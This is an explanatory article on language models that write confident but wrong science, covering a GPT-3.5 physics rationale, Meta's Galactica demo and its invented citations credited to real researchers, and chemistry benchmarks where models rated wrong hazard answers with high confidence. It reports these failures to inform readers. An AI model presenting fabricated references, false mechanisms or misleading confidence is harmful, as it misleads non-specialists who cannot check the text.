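# Authoritative but Wrong Scientific Explanations from Language Models

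## What makes a scientific explanation wrong when it reads well

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts the next piece of text and has usually been trained further to answer questions. It can write scientific prose that has the vocabulary, structure and confidence of expert work but contains false mechanisms, numbers or references. Documented cases come from chemistry, physics, health advice and the reference lists of published papers. Readers without training in the field are the most vulnerable to these errors because they have little to judge by except how the text reads.

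A simple example of the problem is a school physics question from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), a study of how far people trust a model's answers. A 1.5 kg cart runs into a stationary 0.5 kg cart, and the two stick together. Which quantity do the carts have in common immediately afterwards: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, correctly chose velocity. One of the explanations it generated was that velocity "is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions", so the two carts end up with the same one. Velocity is a vector quantity, but collisions do not conserve it.

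What a collision conserves, as long as no outside force acts, is momentum: mass times velocity, added up over everything that takes part. Suppose the heavier cart arrives at 4 m/s. The total momentum beforehand is 1.5 × 4 = 6 kg·m/s, all of it in the moving cart. Afterwards the same 6 kg·m/s belongs to a joined mass of 2 kg, which must therefore move at 3 m/s. For any starting velocity v and common final velocity v′,

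1.5 v = (1.5 + 0.5) v′, so v′ = 0.75 v.

The pair always moves off at three quarters of the heavy cart's original velocity. The heavy cart slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s and the light one went from rest to 3 m/s, so neither kept its initial velocity. If the pair had moved off at 4 m/s, the total momentum would have risen from 6 to 8 kg·m/s without an external force.

Steyvers and colleagues first obtained GPT-3.5's choice of letter, then put that letter into a second prompt and asked for an explanation, so the explanation played no part in reaching the answer. The sentence about velocity quoted above came from a prompt that asked why the model was sure, in as few words as possible. A plain request for an explanation produced a better response, which named the right law, conservation of momentum. When asked for a very short explanation of why it was *not* sure, the model made a muddled remark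 about momentum and then switched to linear momentum as the correct answer.

Even in a longer and more careful version, GPT-3.5 wrongly argued that the carts must share a velocity to keep the total momentum the same. If the carts had bounced apart without losing energy, the heavy one would have left at 2 m/s and the light one at 6 m/s, and the total would still have been 6 kg·m/s. The carts share a velocity because they are stuck together, and conservation of momentum only determines what that velocity is. A reader who half remembers the law from school could easily miss this error.

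### The answer, the mechanism and the evidence

A reader can check such an explanation's answer, the mechanism offered for it, and any evidence cited. One of these being right doesn't guarantee that the others are. The short cart explanation gives the right answer but the wrong mechanism, and it cites no evidence.

Many tests of language models score only the final answer. The cart question comes from MMLU, a collection of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 categories, from high-school to professional level, scored by the letter chosen. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the full set right when Steyvers and colleagues ran it, and its answer to the cart question counts as correct whatever explanation it gives. Such a score is therefore weak evidence about the quality of explanations. This matters because people ask for explanations in order to reuse them. A student who learns the rule that collisions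 conserve velocity will give a wrong answer when next asked how fast the carts are moving.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes an example of the opposite case, a wrong answer with a neat explanation. A riddle describes something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The solution is a coffee bean. One model answered "sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line explanation. It included the claim that a sugar cube, though white, looks dark once it is in the coffee, and it ended with a remark about how nicely everything fitted. Hardly anyone would fall for this, because people know what sugar looks like. Few readers know a reaction intermediate or a detector's noise curve as well, so a line-by-line fit is much more persuasive there.

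### Three kinds of error and what it takes to see them

A *false mechanism* is a stated cause or process that does not produce the effect being explained, even if the final answer is right. Looking up the terms will not expose it. "Vector", "conserved" and "collisions" are all real physics terms, and searching for the last two together turns up many accurate pages, but they are about momentum. The reader has to know which principle applies and under what conditions. A reader can also test whether the mechanism correctly predicts a second case, as with the carts that bounce apart, but only if they already know how that case turns out. Expertise in another field is of limited use, and a good molecular biologist may be no better at judging a claim about superconductors than any other careful reader.

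A *wrong quantity* is a false number, unit or sign, and the reasoning around it may be sound. An explanation of the carts might apply conservation of momentum correctly but give the common velocity as 2 m/s. A reader who knows little physics can multiply 2 kg by 2 m/s, get 4 kg·m/s instead of 6, and reject the figure, because every input is on the page. When the false number is itself an input, such as a melting point, a dose or a physical constant, the arithmetic that follows can be correct and the result still wrong. The reader then needs a reliable table, or enough experience in the field to know roughly how large the figure should be.

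Errors of evidence come in two forms. A *fabricated citation* refers to a work that does not exist. A reader can detect one without knowing the subject, by searching library catalogues and publishers' sites. An *unsupported citation* cites a real work for a claim the work does not make. A search will find the work, which gives the reader false reassurance. If GPT-3.5 had credited its rule about velocity to a real mechanics textbook, a reader would have had to open the book, find the chapter on collisions and understand it well enough to notice that the rule was not there. Careful readers look for logic and citations, and NIST, the US standards institute, warned in its 2024 guidance on generative AI that invented ones can lead people to trust an answer more than they should.

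A non-specialist working alone can thus catch most fabricated references and a fair share of bad arithmetic, but rather few false mechanisms.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token it knows will come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a few hundred of these steps. No step in the basic loop looks anything up. Some products add retrieval, which fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from, but the model still writes its answer token by token.

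The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over an immense body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, whenever its predictions miss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the result. Developers reward outputs that people prefer and, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a check for correctness. (Training can also reward a guess above an admission of ignorance, which makes matters worse.)

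The model therefore stores what it has learned about physics in its weights as many tendencies, at various levels of abstraction, about which words follow which, not as a list of statements with sources. This works better than it sounds for subjects that are widely written about. The political theorist Andrew Routledge gives the example of "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", where the most likely next word also makes the sentence true. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) compares the model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps a walker find north.

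The comparison also suggests that models will write likely but false sentences where the training text is sparse, and where a false sentence differs from a familiar true one by a single word. The cart sentence seems to be an example of the second. Physics textbooks constantly put "conserved" near "collisions". The prompt had already fixed the answer as velocity, so the model made velocity the subject of the sentence and completed it with familiar wording. This is only a plausible reconstruction, because nobody has traced the computation behind that sentence.

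A language model uses the same process to produce a fact that occurred thousands of times in its training data and a filler that merely suits the sentence. Both have the same grammar and confident tone, so readers can't tell them apart from the text alone. Domain style, the notation and tone by which readers recognise expert writing in a field, is a very regular pattern in the training text, and a model can learn it more reliably than any single fact.

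A language model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether its explanation is correct. Steyvers and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to say "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure" about the same answer to the same question about a cart by asking for each one, so the wording reflected the prompt.

Steyvers and colleagues read out the probabilities that models gave to their own answers and found that these tracked correctness to a useful degree. In their illustrative case, a model puts 0.46 on its chosen option, while a person who reads the accompanying explanation puts 0.95 on it. The model therefore contains some information about whether its answer is correct that ordinary chatbots do not show. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) goes too far when it concludes that nobody can meaningfully separate one output from another because "there is no algorithm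 for truth". The probabilities are still an imperfect guide, since a popular misconception can be very probable text.

Newer systems have reduced the problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. On the coffee riddle, one of these reasoning systems compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then chose the coffee bean. The gains are large. Reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger still, so the cart question is an example from an earlier period. But the intermediate steps still come from the same token-by-token process. Before reaching the right answer to the riddle, the system incorrectly wrote that a candle "gets ground down as it burns".

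### Hallucination and its rival names

False content that a model presents as fact is usually called *hallucination*, a term many researchers dislike. NIST prefers "confabulation", and records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that "hallucination" wrongly suggests that a machine has sensory experience and is less considerate of people with mental illness, though it admits that both words come from psychiatry. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed "bullshit" instead, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. In the passage reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, whereas a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. Hicks, Humphries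 and Slater stressed that the same process produces a model's true and false sentences, so a word that implies a malfunction is misleading. Routledge replied that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot has none, and that someone rehearsing a play is also indifferent to the truth of the lines. He prefers narrower words, such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index that approaches 1 as a model's claims become independent of what it internally represents as true; a low value points to an honest mistake. The vocabulary is still unsettled. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) keeps "hallucination" as the general term and reserves "confabulation" for errors that no change at the time of use can fix. It distinguishes these from "semantic illusions", named after the way people answer "two" when asked how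 many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. The cart sentence is a confabulation by NIST's definition but probably not by the 2026 one, because a differently worded prompt was enough to bring out the right law.

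## Galactica, the science model whose demo Meta withdrew in 2022

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, with a public demo. Galactica wrote papers, encyclopedia articles and references in the style of published research. Specialists who asked it about their own subjects found false statements and citations to papers that did not exist, and Meta took the demo down after two days. The developers had chosen the training text with unusual care, but this did not prevent the model from writing falsehoods.

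### The aim and the training text

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) set out to reduce information overload in science. Scientists submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv in May 2022, and a search engine can find papers but cannot combine their contents. The team wanted a model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". It would write literature reviews and lecture notes on request, and perhaps find unnoticed connections between studies. They expected this to become the next way people access scientific knowledge.

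The team belonged to Papers with Code, a group at Meta that ran a website linking machine-learning papers to their software. They assembled a corpus of 106 billion tokens, 83% of it from 48 million papers. Another 6.9% was computer code, 6.5% reference works, 2% scientific databases and 1% filtered web pages. By comparison, social-media conversations made up half of the training text of PaLM, a Google model of the same year. Taylor and colleagues argued that models trained on unselected text may repeat its misinformation, which is "undesirable for scientific tasks which value truth". They trained five versions, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), going through the corpus a little over four times.

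The Galactica team also used the model to help write their paper. It suggested missing citations and topics to discuss, and helped with the abstract and conclusion. The team knew the literature well enough to reject bad suggestions, but a student asking for an explanation of something new lacks the knowledge to do this.

### How Galactica produced a citation

A citation in a scientific paper is usually a number, or a name and a year, which gives a model little to learn from. The team replaced each citation with the cited paper's title and an author's surname, set between two special markers. After training on enough of these, the model learns to predict a title after the opening marker. A user who wants a reference for a sentence adds that marker at the end, and the model predicts a title from the preceding words without consulting a catalogue.

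Taylor and colleagues also tried identifying each paper by an alphanumeric code instead of its title. Titles produced more accurate citations, but smaller models were more prone to invent titles than codes. Both results probably occur because a title shares words with the passage that cites it. Those words help the model find the right title, but they also let it make up one that fits the passage and belongs to no paper.

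In one test, the team used 1,869 passages from papers they had kept out of the training text. The largest version of Galactica named the reference that the passage cited 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search system in the comparison. On 110 concepts from outside machine learning, such as the Breit–Wigner distribution in physics, Galactica named the paper that introduced the concept 69.1% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the best search system.

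These were impressive results for 2022, but the accuracy score counts two different kinds of failure equally. When a search system fails, it returns a real paper that may be irrelevant. Galactica could also cite a paper that does not exist. A model can therefore beat a search engine on this test and still be the worse tool for someone who does not know the literature.

Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, later blamed the invented references partly on a setting. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert interviewed him (Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*), and Taylor said that the citation method worked well but that the team had raised the *temperature* to 0.7 for the demo. This improved the prose at the expense of the citations. Temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable token. If the model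 gives a token probability p, then at temperature T the software draws that token with a probability proportional to

p^(1/T).

When the temperature T is near 0, the software always picks the most probable token, and at T = 1 it samples from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a real title is ten tokens long, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a single rival 0.1. At T = 0.7, the right token's probability rises to about 0.958, so the chance of drawing all ten correctly is 0.958¹⁰, or about 0.65. About a third of attempts would therefore get the title wrong, even though the model ranked the right token first at every step.

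The setting could thus have done real damage, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model missed the actual reference in nearly two out of three passages in the team's own test. Taylor also recalled that the model sometimes cited a general review article when it had no specific paper to cite. Such an article exists, but it may not support the claim.

More was at stake than the demo. Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers, to build a writing assistant that would insert citations on request.

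### What the knowledge tests showed

Before the release, the team tested how much science the model could recall without worked examples in the prompt. They asked for 434 popular equations by name, such as Bessel's differential equation, and marked the results by hand. They also gave it the starting materials of chemical reactions and asked for the products. For instance, sulfuric acid and sodium chloride give sodium hydrogen sulfate and hydrogen chloride. For biomedicine, they used facts stored as triples, each consisting of two things, such as a drug and a disease, and the relation between them. The table compares Galactica's scores, as reported by Taylor and colleagues, with those of GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time.

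| Knowledge tested | GPT-3 | Galactica, 1.3 billion parameters | Galactica, 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named equations | 49.0% | 20.5% | 68.2% |
| Products of chemical reactions | 35.1% | 14.4% | 43.1% |
| Groups to which minerals belong | 18.3% | 10.3% | 29.4% |
| Constellations of galaxy clusters | 20.8% | 14.2% | 24.2% |
| Properties of the 20 common amino acids | 14.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
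| Biomedical facts | 8.4% | 7.2% | 8.0% |

A famous equation appears in thousands of papers in nearly the same notation, so a model that learns how physicists write will also learn the equation. Chemical notation helps somewhat, because both sides of a reaction must contain the same atoms and families of reactions follow the same pattern, which narrows the choice of products. But a sentence about which disease a drug treats is grammatical with any disease in it, so learning to write such sentences teaches a model almost nothing about which of them are true.

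The scores also improved unevenly with model size. From the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 120-billion-parameter one, the scores for equations and reactions both roughly tripled, while the score for biomedical facts rose from 7.2% to 8.0%.

There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Taylor and colleagues suspected that the biomedical score mostly reflected awkward prompts, and every large model they tested scored between 7% and 10%. The tests also differ in how many wrong answers are possible and how strict the marking is. Rarity in the training text cannot be the only difficulty, because biochemists have written extensively about amino acids, yet Galactica got only 21% right. Perhaps a model easily mixes up twenty facts that share the same wording and differ only in their values, but the tests do not settle that.

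Galactica's wrong answers are written in the same technical style as its right ones, and a differential equation with one wrong term is typeset as well as the correct one. Even on equations, its best subject, the largest version failed on about 138 of 434.

Taylor made a more favourable point about GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Galactica solved about 48% of them at the first attempt but 98% when allowed a hundred attempts. He concluded that the model had the knowledge but lacked reliability. However, a model with only a 4% chance of solving a problem on each try would solve it about 98% of the time in a hundred tries, and someone who asks for one explanation gets only one try.

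### Two days online

Meta opened the demo on 15 November 2022, on a website that described its mission as organising science. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that users could type a text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2022) quotes the tweet.

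Meta removed the demo early on Thursday, 17 November, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New 'AI For Science' Because It's Broken and Terrible*. The company thanked people for their feedback and described the demo as paused, with the models still available to researchers. Most accounts say the demo lasted three days. That figure seems to come from an MIT Technology Review headline, which Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* repeated. The MIT Technology Review article, published on 18 November, dated the removal to "yesterday". The demo was online on three calendar dates, but for only about two days.

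### Absurd prompts and specialists' questions

Many of the best-known outputs came from people trying to make the model look foolish. One user asked for research on the benefits of eating crushed glass. The generated paper included the sentence "Crushed glass is a source of dietary silicon" and then connected this with healthy bones, according to JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues in *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, an article for Wikipedia's community newspaper, the *Signpost*. A generated review described studies in which pigs gained more weight and died less often on a diet containing glass. Another user generated an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space.

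Galactica had no step at which it could reject a premise. The demo ran a *base model*, which has had pre-training but no post-training. A base model continues whatever document the user begins, so it continues a heading about bears in space with an article on that subject. JPxG and colleagues compare this to a prompt about why Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada, which a model will complete with reasons.

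Meta's filter for Galactica screened queries by topic but could not judge whether the answers were true. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". The filter therefore blocked legitimate searches for AIDS research but allowed a fabricated article about bears in space.

Specialists who asked Galactica ordinary questions about their own work found more serious problems than the article about eating glass, which any reader could doubt. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, described his tests in a Twitter thread. AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* reports that he asked how to estimate realistic 3D avatars of clothed people from a single image or video. Galactica offered a paper and a software repository by Albert Pumarola, a real researcher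 at Meta's own Reality Labs, but neither the paper nor the repository existed. In another test, Galactica wrote an abstract for a nonexistent paper and credited it to Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google.

Black wrote of his tests that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He predicted that such text would get into real submissions, and that Pumarola and Alldieck would receive citations for papers they had never written. Invented references later appeared in published work.

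Snoswell and Burgess, two Australian researchers writing in The Conversation, asked Galactica to explain technical concepts from their own fields. It used the right terms but got the details wrong, for example by mixing up those of related algorithms. Looking up the terms would not expose such errors.

According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judged 85% of a Galactica-generated encyclopedia article about himself to be incorrect, though plausibly worded. When the *Signpost*'s writers requested an article about their own newspaper, Galactica generated one that said it had started out in print, although it never had a print edition. A humanities scholar described a milder problem in jill/txt's *Generating research papers reveals our cliches*. Galactica's text on the harms of machine vision included a warning that literature linking these harms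 to feminist theory might be hard to find. The scholar thought this was not exactly wrong, but the sort of thing a new master's student would write.

These are single tests by people who picked their own questions and had reason to publish the striking failures, so they do not give an error rate. Marcus's 85% describes one article. But the results are consistent with the scores in the paper, and they come from the readers best placed to judge.

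### Would better data have prevented this?

The case for a curated corpus depends on the assumption that models write falsehoods because they were trained on them, which is sometimes true. Taylor and colleagues tested this roughly with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects that measures how truthful a model's answers are. If bad web text were the main cause of failure, a model trained on research papers should have done far better than the others. The largest Galactica model scored 26%, against 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, two larger general models. Taylor and colleagues concluded that data alone does not explain why language models struggle with this test. The test is only a rough one because research papers in the sciences offer little help with questions about law or finance.

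The crushed-glass paper shows more clearly why the assumption fails. Glass is mostly silica, a compound of silicon, and nutrition researchers have studied whether silicon helps bone. Both statements could come from excellent papers, but the model combines them into a falsehood by presenting crushed glass as a dietary source of silicon. Even if an editor removes every false sentence from a corpus, a model can still build new ones from what remains, just as GPT-3 built its rule about colliding carts from the language of sound physics textbooks.

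The training objective does nothing to prevent such combinations. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote in a letter to his readers, *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (Ng, 2022), that a model that makes up facts can still do well at predicting its training text. The linguist Emily Bender was sharper in *Stochastic Parrot Galactica*, a podcast with the sociologist Alex Hanna (Bender and Hanna, 2022), where she said the developers had mistaken the form of research output for its content. The reaction scores suggest that her criticism is a little too strong, because a model that predicts the right products has learned something about chemistry as well as about chemists' prose, but it is a fair description of the biomedical score.

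Training a model on research papers may make its errors harder to see. Snoswell and Burgess noted that published articles lean towards certainty and positive results, and that Galactica combined this tone with wrong answers. People say they are unsure less often in research papers than on web forums, so a model trained mostly on papers will have less of that language to imitate.

Curation did help. Galactica recalled more equations than GPT-3. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that it hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. Its equation and TruthfulQA scores fit that claim, but it did slightly worse than GPT-3 and BLOOM on biomedical facts. The gains are hard to credit to the papers alone, because the team also added sample questions and tasks to the training text. They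 acknowledged that they had not separated the effect of these additions from that of the scientific corpus.

*GALACTICA 120 B*, Meta's own model card for the weights, warns that Galactica is often prone to hallucination and that a high-quality academic corpus "does not prevent this", especially for less-cited concepts. Readers are also least likely to know these concepts already.

### The defence and the disclaimers

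LeCun defended Galactica throughout. When the demo closed, he tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it" and asked whether the critics were happy. His complaint is reasonable for the prompts about glass and bears, but it doesn't apply to Black, or to Snoswell and Burgess, who used the model for roughly what its website advertised.

LeCun's better argument, as The Decoder reported it, was that Galactica resembled a driving assistant in a car. It was a convenience for authors who would still do the thinking and whose papers would still contain new science. The comparison works for an author writing about a familiar subject, who can see that a paragraph has confused two algorithms just as a driver can see the car leaving its lane. It fails for a reader outside the field, who sees no comparable sign that the text is wrong.

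LeCun also pointed out that the feared mass misuse of language models had largely not happened. Ng reported this argument and took a middle position. He supported the researchers, admired the technical work and asked for less vitriol, but he also wanted a more thorough assessment before release, perhaps through trials with limited access. He thought part of the anger came from distrust of Meta. Stability AI had met little criticism for releasing an image generator with few safeguards. Distrust may well explain the intensity of the reaction, but it does not affect whether Black's references existed.

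Taylor gave his account a year after the launch, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2023)). He said that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth of the staff of comparable projects. They were overstretched, "lost situational awareness", and released a base model without checks. They had released the demo partly to learn what scientists would ask, but journalists asked about things outside its domain. "But yes we should have known better," he added. In the interview with Lambert he was less contrite and called the criticism overblown, and Lambert agreed. He also doubted that a better model would have changed the outcome, given Meta's reputation.

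Taylor's statement also mentions four disclaimers about hallucination. According to AI Business, every output carried a warning that it might be unreliable. The website warned that truthful output was not guaranteed, even from models trained on "high-quality data like Galactica". It also said that the model did best on well-cited concepts and that some of its text might look authentic but be inaccurate. TechTalks' *Three key takeaways from Meta's Galactica AI* (2022) credits the developers with honesty for the warning about truthfulness.

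The warnings were true but gave readers very little to act on. Suppose that three statements in ten are false. A reader who takes the warning seriously still cannot tell which three. They can reject the whole explanation or check all of it, and checking takes expertise they lack. Snoswell and Burgess concluded that if only a subject expert can verify a summary, the tool is no use for explaining. It might still serve as "fancy autocomplete" for people who are already competent. The advice about well-cited concepts is more useful because it separates safer questions from riskier ones, but a newcomer often does not know how well cited a concept is.

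Readers also miss the warning when someone copies only the generated paragraph into a manuscript. Black was concerned about this kind of spread when he wrote that a notice about hallucinations was not enough. On the website, the disclaimers appeared alongside promotion, and TechTalks thought the vague language of the paper, website and tweets had overshadowed them. Taylor, who had hoped that people would take the model "warts and all", accepted that the disclaimers had not worked. Later experiments have measured how such warnings affect readers' trust.

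### Later releases

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after the Galactica demo closed. ChatGPT also wrote fluent falsehoods, a problem that OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement and called challenging to fix, but the public was far more forgiving. Taylor attributes much of the difference to the chat format, and some to OpenAI being less burdened by past controversy than Meta.

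Meta changed how it released models. Pineau told VentureBeat that the company had misjudged expectations, had published no guide to responsible use with Galactica, and would now "manage the release". Its next large model, the general-purpose Llama, came out in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get it, which LeCun attributed to the reception of Galactica. Within about a week, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The form was meant to control who could run the model and did not make false explanations easier to recognise.

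Galactica's weights are still free to download in 2026 under a non-commercial licence, and the model card advises against using them in a product without safeguards. Taylor and colleagues had given similar advice in the original paper. They called a layer for verifying a model's output "critical" and expected that fine-grained facts, such as the characteristics of a particular exoplanet, would probably need retrieval, but the demo had no verification layer or retrieval.

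## Chemistry answers compared with those of chemists

In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) gave many models and a group of chemists the same chemistry questions. The best model easily outscored the best chemist, but several models could not identify which of their answers were wrong. Other researchers have since graded reaction mechanisms step by step, and models do much worse on those.

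### The questions and the chemists

The test, ChemBench, has 2,788 questions. The team compiled 1,039 by hand, many from university exams and question banks, and generated the rest semi-automatically, partly from chemical databases. At least two scientists besides the original curator reviewed each question. Most are multiple-choice, and a partly correct answer counts as wrong.

Nineteen chemists answered a subset of 236 questions. Of the 16 who described their training, 13 were doctoral students, two had gone beyond a first postdoctoral post and one had a bachelor's degree. They could not skip questions. For part of the subset they could search the web and use drawing software, but they could not consult a language model or another person. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist.

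The comparison with chemists is weaker evidence about expertise than it sounds. The questions cover all of chemistry, and a doctoral student usually knows one part of it well, so most of the volunteers were close to non-specialists on many of them. Exam questions also favour wide reading. On a sample from the question bank for a German certificate in handling restricted chemicals, GPT-4 got 71% right and the chemists 3%. Yet toxicity and safety was one of the models' weaker topics overall.

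Models also did badly when they had to work out a molecule's shape. One task asked how many signals a compound would show in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. Atoms in equivalent positions share a signal, so the answer depends on the molecule's symmetry. The best models struggled, and o1-preview got 22% right. The comparison with people is a little unfair here, because the chemists saw a drawing and the models got only SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Kevin Jablonka, one of ChemBench's creators, said in Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* that models struggle to infer symmetry or connectivity from this text.

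If models reasoned about structure, complicated molecules should be harder for them than simple ones. Mirza and colleagues found no such relation. They suspect that performance depends instead on how closely a molecule resembles those in the training data.

### Stated confidence

Wrong answers would do less harm if models flagged them. Mirza and colleagues therefore gave several leading models each question again and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could answer it correctly. For some models, the ratings had no meaningful relation to whether the answers were correct.

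On seven questions about the safety of chemical compounds, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 1.0 for the one it got right and 4.0 for the six it got wrong. A reader who kept only the high-confidence answers would have kept false ones about hazards. Seven questions are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was better calibrated overall, but on questions about hazard pictograms its average confidence was 2.0 for right answers and 1.83 for wrong ones, which barely distinguishes them.

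Steyvers and colleagues found more useful information in the probabilities that models assign to their answers. Mirza and colleagues chose stated ratings for their main test partly because many companies do not release those probabilities. A student who asks a chatbot whether two cleaning products are safe to mix must rely on the chatbot's words alone.

### Grading the steps of a mechanism

Like MMLU, ChemBench scores only the final answer. Organic chemists usually explain a reaction by its *mechanism*, a step-by-step account of which bonds break and form as the starting materials turn into products. Each step must start from exactly the molecule the previous step produced, conserve every atom and the total charge, and happen faster under the stated conditions than any other reaction the molecules could undergo.

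Chemists describe nearly all steps in a reaction mechanism with a few terms, such as proton transfer, addition and elimination. Each term names a common process, so almost any step sounds reasonable on its own. When a mechanism is impossible, the error is usually in a detail of the structure or in how two steps connect.

Xu and Zhang (2025), in *oMeBench*, graded models on 196 reactions with 858 steps, taken mostly from textbooks and databases. They first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to extract the reactions, and experts then had to correct 189 of the 196 entries by hand. For each step, a model under test must name the type of step and write the resulting molecule in SMILES. Software aligns these steps with the reference mechanism and computes

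S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Here aₖ is 1 if both the type and the molecule match at step k, and 0 otherwise. The weights wₖ add up to 1, and harder steps get larger ones. For the Nazarov cyclisation, a four-step reaction that closes a ring, the weights are about 0.10, 0.57, 0.24 and 0.08. A model that gets everything right except the ring closure, the second step, scores only 0.43. (A gentler version of the score gives partial credit for similar molecules.)

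Xu and Zhang later added models from 2026. The table gives some of their results in per cent.

| Model | Molecules that software can read | Steps of the right type | Score S, all reactions | Score S, hard reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 90.4 | 51.9 | 23.6 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 66.6 | 42.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.2 | 63.5 | 47.6 | 32.6 |

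Models have improved quickly, but the two newest in the table still earn less than half of the available marks, even though the SMILES notation they write is almost faultless. When the prompt included three worked mechanisms of similar reactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 47.6% to 69.9%. Randomly chosen examples helped several earlier models very little, so the improvement probably comes from having a similar mechanism to adapt.

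*Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (Dang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is to predict a whole reaction sequence than a single step. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro and other models on 319 problems from a Japanese workbook. Given the correct molecule at each point, Gemini 3 Pro predicted the next one correctly 49.8% of the time on the basic problems and 32.7% on those from research laboratories. When it had to write the whole pathway and the product itself, it succeeded on 22.3% of the basic problems and 1.0% of the research ones. The problems average about six steps, and even small chances of error accumulate over a sequence, as in the example of Galactica's titles.

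These scores are probably somewhat too low, because a reaction can have more than one defensible mechanism. Dang and colleagues concede that exact matching may give plausible alternatives too little credit. In *Enhancing Multi-Step Chemical Mechanism Prediction with Graph-Guided Preference Data*, a 2026 paper on a specialised model, chemists judged one predicted mechanism more reasonable than the reference answer. One oMeBench case study makes the doubtful claim that a route from a sulfonylhydrazone to an alkene is "nonphysical", but the route is essentially the Shapiro reaction, which chemists have used for decades. That reaction needs a strong base, and the question specified only "base".

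### A wrong mechanism, line by line

Another oMeBench case study is much less open to dispute. An amino ketone with 8 carbon atoms reacts with ethyl acetoacetate, an ester with 6. They lose two molecules of water and form a pyrrole, which has a five-membered ring of four carbons and one nitrogen. Water contains no carbon, so the product must have 14 carbon atoms. The table gives the number of carbons in each structure that Xu and Zhang print for the model's six steps.

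| Step | The model's label | What happens in the printed structure | Carbons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nucleophilic addition | A carbon of the ester attacks the amino ketone, and the two molecules join | 14 |
| 2 | Elimination | Water leaves and a double bond forms | 14 |
| 3 | Nucleophilic addition | The nitrogen attacks another carbon and closes a five-membered ring | 14 |
| 4 | Elimination | The ring now has six members | 15 |
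| 5 | Proton transfer | Two large groups have moved to new places on the ring | 15 |
| 6 | Elimination | Two hydrogen atoms disappear, and the ring still has six members | 15 |

Step 4 is impossible because an elimination removes atoms, and this one adds a carbon. Step 5 is also wrong because a proton transfer moves only a hydrogen ion. The expert annotators also rejected the first three steps, because in the accepted mechanism the nitrogen reacts first. Rejecting those steps seems harsh, since step 1 forms a bond that the real product contains, and after step 3 the model needed only to remove one more molecule of water and shift a hydrogen.

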